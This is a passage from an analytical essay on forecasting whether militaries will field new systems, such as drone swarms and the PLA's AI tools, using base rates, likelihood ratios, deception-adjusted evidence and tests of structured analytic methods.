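Militaries succeeded more often when they added to existing equipment than when they built a whole new system. The armed Predator and the Chinese missile reached service, while the deep-strike drone, Future Combat Systems and the Soviet network did not. Urgent wartime need also put equipment into use before the official paperwork was complete, as with drones in Iraq and later in Ukraine. Repeated use by ordinary troops or staff was a good sign for both Maven and Ukraine's supply robots.

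Other conclusions rest on much less evidence. The Chinese missile is the only case in which a textbook gave years of warning, and the Soviet theorists, who were at least as authoritative, are a counterexample. The evidence that scripted exercises mislead comes largely from Zapad-2021. The Gospel is the only clear case of an important system that left no purchasing record, though such cases are inherently hard to find. The missed official targets are all American. Nobody seems to have tested how well patents predict fielding.

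The table can't supply base rates either. It covers systems that people still write about because they succeeded or failed spectacularly, so it leaves out dull outcomes, such as a radio that arrived two years late.

### From a question to a probability

A forecast starts with a question that names a system, a force, a stage and a date, such as whether three PLA brigades will each hold a drone swarm by the end of 2029.

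The analyst should next choose a base rate and state which group of past systems it comes from. Only one of the 13 pre-war Russian ground robots on Bendett's list (8 per cent) went on to do its intended job in Ukraine. With so few cases, the true rate for such robots could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 36 per cent. The American rate of roughly half is for completed prototypes, so it would be far too high for a system that an army has only requested.

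Good comparison groups are scarce. Connable, who runs the non-profit Battle Research Group, warns that baseline data on land warfare are inadequate, so NATO's purchases may not be the best answer even to the threat from Russia. He uses a new Ground Combat Database to show what analysts can learn from many cases over time, and says better data are readily available. Combat data can show which equipment matters in battle, but his complaint about inadequate data applies at least as strongly to records of which systems armies started and dropped.

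The analyst then adjusts the base rate for each piece of evidence using a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the army will field the system than if it won't. Counts make this easier to follow, and intelligence analysts have reasoned better about probabilities after training with diagrams of counts. For example, an army might field 100 of 1,000 comparable systems, and issue public tenders for 60 of those 100 and for 180 of the 900 it never fields. A tender is then three times as common among the fielded systems (60 per cent against 20), so its likelihood ratio is 3. Of the 240 systems with a tender, 60 are fielded, so a tender raises the probability of fielding from 10 per cent to 25 per cent, but fielding is still unlikely.

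Odds make the arithmetic shorter. A probability of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. Multiplying 0.11 by 3 gives odds of 0.33, and 0.33 divided by 1.33 is 25 per cent, as before.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst finds a tender, a patent, a doctrinal article and an exercise report that all concern one drone swarm. Every number in this example is made up:

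| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | – | 0.11 | 10% |
| Tender | 3 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Patent | 1.5 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Doctrinal article | 2 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Exercise report | 4 | 4.00 | 80% |

The 80 per cent is correct only if the four records are independent, meaning that once the analyst knows whether the army will field the swarm, seeing one record doesn't make the others any more or less likely. But one programme office may write the tender and pay the laboratory that files the patent, while one of its officers writes the article. The patent and the article then show that the programme exists, which the analyst already knew from the tender.

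When records depend on one another, the ratio for each new record has to take account of those already counted. For the patent, the analyst should ask how much more probable it is if the army will field the swarm than if it will not, *given that there has been a tender*. If the programme would have produced a patent and an article whether or not the swarm worked, both ratios are close to 1, and the three records have a combined ratio of about 3 instead of 9. Including the exercise report, which has a ratio of 4, makes the odds 0.11 × 3 × 4, or 1.33, and the probability 57 per cent.

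Partial dependence gives an answer in between, such as 67 per cent if the patent and the article together contribute a factor of 1.5. The exercise report may not be independent either, since the same office could have arranged the demonstration. An analyst who multiplied separate ratios for the four kinds of record on the Future Combat Systems would have become very confident that the Army would form the planned brigades, which it never did.

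A missing record is also evidence if the analyst looked for it and had reason to expect it. Suppose exercise reports appear for 60 per cent of the systems that an army goes on to field and 15 per cent of those it doesn't. Finding a report multiplies the odds of fielding by 60/15, or 4. The chances of finding none are 40 and 85 per cent, so a missing report multiplies the odds by 40/85, or 0.47. If the first three records together still multiply the odds by 3, the missing report lowers the probability of fielding to about 14 per cent.

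That is only slightly above the base rate of 10, despite a tender, a patent and an article. The absence of a report means little in the month after a contract, but it means much more a year before the deadline, because by then a swarm on its way to brigades should have appeared in training.

### When doctrine and purchases don't match

An army that writes a great deal about a system but appears to buy nothing may be buying in secret. In the Chinese case, secret work on a missile was well under way. The country's industry may also not yet be able to build the system, as in the Soviet case, where officers wrote brilliantly about a network that their factories couldn't supply. Or the army's theorists may be describing another country's project.

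The best evidence for telling the two apart would have been engineering work on the hardest part of the problem, such as the Chinese papers on missile guidance, because an essay about the future doesn't require such work.

Changes in people's jobs are another useful sign. Morgan (1995), in *Employment of indications and warning methods to forecast potentially hostile revolutions*, applied to military change the methods that intelligence services use to detect a coming attack, which look for observable steps that an enemy must take first. Morgan's signs of organisational change include new commands and career paths, and the signs of doctrinal change include a different curriculum in military schools. A new career path is stronger evidence than an essay, which can be written in an afternoon, because it commits officers for years. Such a sign can still come late, as when Ukraine created its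 drone branch only after drones had proved effective.

Purchases without doctrine are just as ambiguous. A small purchase may be an experiment or a routine product, such as a camera at a base gate, that needs no new doctrine. The doctrine may also exist but be secret, as much of the PLA's is, or it may lag behind what units already use.

Maven's users were well ahead of the doctrine writers. A photo caption in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the head of a joint doctrine team at the National Guard Bureau learning to use Maven in a class in February 2026, nearly two years after the Pentagon signed a contract for thousands of users.

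A second order helps distinguish adoption from an experiment, especially if it comes from users. Officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that Maven's higher contract ceiling was only a forecast of demand, but several headquarters already had the software. An analyst who finds one small PLA contract for a planning tool should look for similar evidence of adoption, such as a maintenance contract, a training course or the same product at another headquarters.

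### Patents alone

A patent with no related tender, article or exercise is weak evidence. The inventor may have filed it to get a promotion, the laboratory may have dropped the idea, or the design may be good but ten years early. The project may also have done so well that the next contract was secret.

The six Chinese patent applications on language models for intelligence work are decent evidence that the institutes took the subject seriously, but they don't show whether an intelligence unit received the designs.

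The next step is to look for the same inventors or institute in another kind of record, ideally a test with results or a contract with a named user. If one of those institutes won a contract to install its system at a theatre headquarters, the contract would provide most of the evidence of adoption, and the patent would help explain what the headquarters was getting.

Patents that solve different parts of one problem may be stronger evidence together than their separate ratios suggest. Morgan lists the merging of separate lines of research as a sign of technical change, and O'Hanlon missed such a combination in robotics. An institute with patents on swarm control, jam-resistant radio and a cheap airframe is probably closer to a working swarm than one with thirty patents on control alone.

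### Exercises without orders

When a system appears in an exercise but no public order follows, the army may be testing it before deciding whether to buy, displaying it to the public or foreign customers, or buying it in secret, among other possibilities.

The Uran-9's appearance at Zapad-2021 seems to have been both a trial and a show. According to Mönch, the Russian defence ministry had received 20 of the robots in April 2021, five months before the exercise, but had yet to decide how many more to buy. That autumn, a forecaster should have given high odds to one Russian unit having some Uran-9s but low odds to ordinary brigades using them in a war, because the hard questions about spare parts, losses and price were still open.

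UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet with reason to mock Russian weapons, reports that Myanmar's military leaders watched demonstrations of the robot over several years and that no public contract followed. If potential foreign buyers see a weapon demonstrated and don't buy it, that is mild evidence against the weapon, since they may know more about its price and faults than outsiders do.

An order for a stated quantity would have been the most useful next observation. A contract for spare parts or a course for ordinary operators would have been almost as useful, but another exercise with the same 20 robots would have added very little.

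### Use without any record

Sometimes a system appears in a war without any official record of it. The troops may have built it themselves, as with early FPV drones, or an intelligence unit may have developed it, as with the Gospel. It may also be a single machine that somebody filmed for publicity.

Evidence that several units use a system, or evidence from the enemy, would help to rule out the possibility that only one machine is in use. In April 2024 a soldier of Russia's 74th Guards Motorised Rifle Brigade wrote on Telegram that several of the volunteers' Kurier robots had attacked Ukrainian trenches with machine guns. He claimed that they surprised the defenders and caused casualties. Footage dated 29 March shows Ukrainian FPV drones finding and destroying several Kuriers during an assault. Bendett thinks the soldier's account and the footage may be of the same event.

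The soldier had reason to praise the robots, and the Ukrainian side had reason to show them burning, so neither account is good evidence of how well they worked. But both place Kuriers in an assault, so an analyst could be fairly sure that Russian troops had used them that spring.

A forecaster who starts from tenders or patents can't assign odds to a system that has neither, so the forecast should allow for systems missing from those records. If, for example, five of the last 20 systems that an army used in combat had no earlier official record, a list of candidates drawn from such records will probably miss about a quarter of the next ones. The forecaster should state that estimate and also read soldiers' fundraising appeals, officers' talks and prize announcements.

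### Deception and disappearing records

These ratios hold only if the army isn't trying to fool the analyst. In the worked example, exercise reports appeared for 15 per cent of the systems that the army never fielded. If the army also staged convincing reports for another 20 per cent of those systems, the ratio for a report would fall from 4 to about 1.7 (60/35), and the forecast would fall from 57 per cent to 36.

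Hiding real activity has the opposite effect. If the army conceals half of its exercises, reports appear for only 30 per cent of the systems it will field. The likelihood ratio for finding no report is then 0.82 instead of 0.47, and the probability that the army will field the system rises from 14 per cent to about 22.

When records disagree, analysts should most heavily discount those that are easiest to fake. A video of ten robots on a parade ground is easier to fake than a year of spare-parts orders. A false tender would be awkward because real companies would waste money bidding for it. Haver warns that Chinese counterintelligence could use generative AI to produce convincing false material for Western analysts. She does not describe an actual incident, but the PLA has asked suppliers for a library of fake video, audio and text, so it may soon have the means to do this.

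Officials can also remove the records. In March 2023 China's internet regulator told data companies to restrict foreign access to sensitive information. The American Foreign Policy Council lists patents, procurement documents, academic journals, company registrations and official yearbooks among the restricted material. These include much of what analysts of the PLA read.

According to Bloomberg's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report that May, American think-tank studies had alarmed senior Chinese officials and were part of the reason for the restrictions. One was *Silicon Twist*, a CSET paper that used thousands of purchasing records to study the Chinese military's access to American-designed AI chips. The newspaper's sources were unnamed, and a CSET spokeswoman said the centre didn't know what had triggered the restrictions. China was also putting pressure on foreign consultancies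 and had just passed a broader counter-espionage law, so the studies were probably one cause among several. CSET confirmed that it was notified in March of changes to its access to CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic papers.

Even after access narrowed, Probasco and colleagues obtained more than 9,000 tenders from 2023 and 2024, but those have since gone offline too.

A fall in the number of tenders after 2023 could mean that the PLA was buying less or that foreigners could see fewer of its tenders. The absence of a tender is therefore weaker evidence now than in 2020 that the PLA is not buying a system. Officials also probably remove the most revealing documents first, so the remaining records may make the PLA look less ambitious than it is.

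Analysts should save a dated copy of anything they rely on and record the search that found it. Publishing the document shows its owner what to hide next, but withholding it prevents other researchers from checking the claim. A reasonable compromise would be for a second institution to hold a copy and make it available to researchers on request.

### Whether structured methods help

Intelligence services have long had a method for weighing conflicting evidence, called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to stop analysts from favouring their first idea, and official handbooks in the United States and Britain include it. The analyst draws a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. The analyst then chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, without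 counting the evidence for it.

This rule can give odd results. Suppose four records strongly support the idea that brigades will get the swarm, and one strongly conflicts with it. The idea that the army will drop the swarm has almost no support, but only one record mildly conflicts with it. ACH would rank the second idea higher.

ACH also has no step for base rates. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that it will diverge from the standard rule of probability when the hypotheses are far from equally likely at the start, and hypotheses about adoption usually are. If the analyst in the worked example had left out the base rate and started at even odds, the same evidence would have produced a probability of 92 per cent instead of 57.

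Dhami and her colleagues tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half were trained in ACH and told to use it, and the rest worked as they liked. Each analyst had to judge which of four tribes a detainee belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 clues. Most of the ACH group counted supporting evidence, which broke the method's central rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. In the untrained group, 80 per cent drew up a table similar to the one used in ACH.

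The ACH group was no more accurate than the others, although it was much better at judging which clues were informative. Each person's probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100 per cent. The average total was 177 per cent in the ACH group and 154 per cent among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The few other experiments, mostly small, also show little overall benefit.

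Simple arithmetic helped more. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 reduced the average error by 35 per cent. Averaging the adjusted estimates of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 per cent, and most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three people. Averaging random guesses reduced error about as much, so much of this gain came from cancelling out noise. The method is still an easy improvement for an office with only three analysts.

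The ACH table is worth keeping for comparing what each record would look like under each hypothesis. Likelihood ratios are better entries than ratings of "consistent" or "inconsistent" because they measure support as well as conflict and can be combined with a base rate.

### Invented numbers and false precision

Nobody has measured these ratios, so an analyst who assigns a tender a ratio of 3 is guessing. Multiplying guesses produces a figure such as 57 per cent that looks like a measurement. War on the Rocks' *The Futures Problem* compares much long-range forecasting to alchemy because bold claims give military planners a false sense of certainty. Numbers can also create false certainty, especially when people quote them without the assumptions behind them.

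The objection is right about the second digit. Suppose the base rate could be between 5 and 20 per cent, the first three records together could multiply the odds by 2 to 4, and the exercise report could multiply them by a further 2 to 6. The probability then ranges from 17 to 86 per cent. An honest analyst would report that range, or say "perhaps a little better than even, with very low confidence".

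But an analyst who wrote "likely" instead would have relied on the same guesses without showing them. When the analyst writes the numbers down, a colleague can object that the tender and the patent came from one office, and both can see how much that changes the answer. They can also see where more research would help. In this example, a better base rate would narrow the range more than a better ratio for the first three records. If the analyst applies the same assumptions to twenty systems, the ranking may be useful even when the individual percentages are inaccurate.

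None of this makes an invented ratio true. The only way to improve it is to keep the forecast and check it later.

### Keeping a forecast running

Jensen and Hollenbeck's *The Futures Problem* recommends a "running estimate" that small teams revise as new information arrives. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) suggests updating forecasts at regular intervals or whenever the underlying data change, and considers Delphi surveys well suited to this. In a Delphi survey, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Anonymity keeps a general or a famous professor from dominating the group. Some researchers worry that the search for consensus suppresses useful dissent, so organisers should keep outlying answers as well as the median.

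The council also passes on a checklist that covers whether data are current, complete, unbiased and relevant, and how they were gathered. The PLA's tenders do well on relevance but badly on completeness, because the secret ones are missing. The council advises using more than one kind of forecasting method, such as trend analysis and an expert panel, because a single method can miss information.

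Forecasts of fielding should be judged by their accuracy, because an analyst who never checks whether brigades received the swarm described in a tender can't learn how well tenders predict fielding. The council argues that a forecast succeeds if it leads to a better decision, even if it proves inaccurate, but that standard is better suited to a manager choosing research projects.

A useful log would record the question, the base rate, and each new record with its ratio before the outcome is known. After five years, the analyst could count how many systems with a tender had reached units, and how many without one. The first results would be rough. If ten of 100 systems reached units, and six of those ten and 18 of the other 90 had tenders, the measured ratio would be 3, but chance alone means the true ratio could be anywhere between about 1.6 and 5.8.
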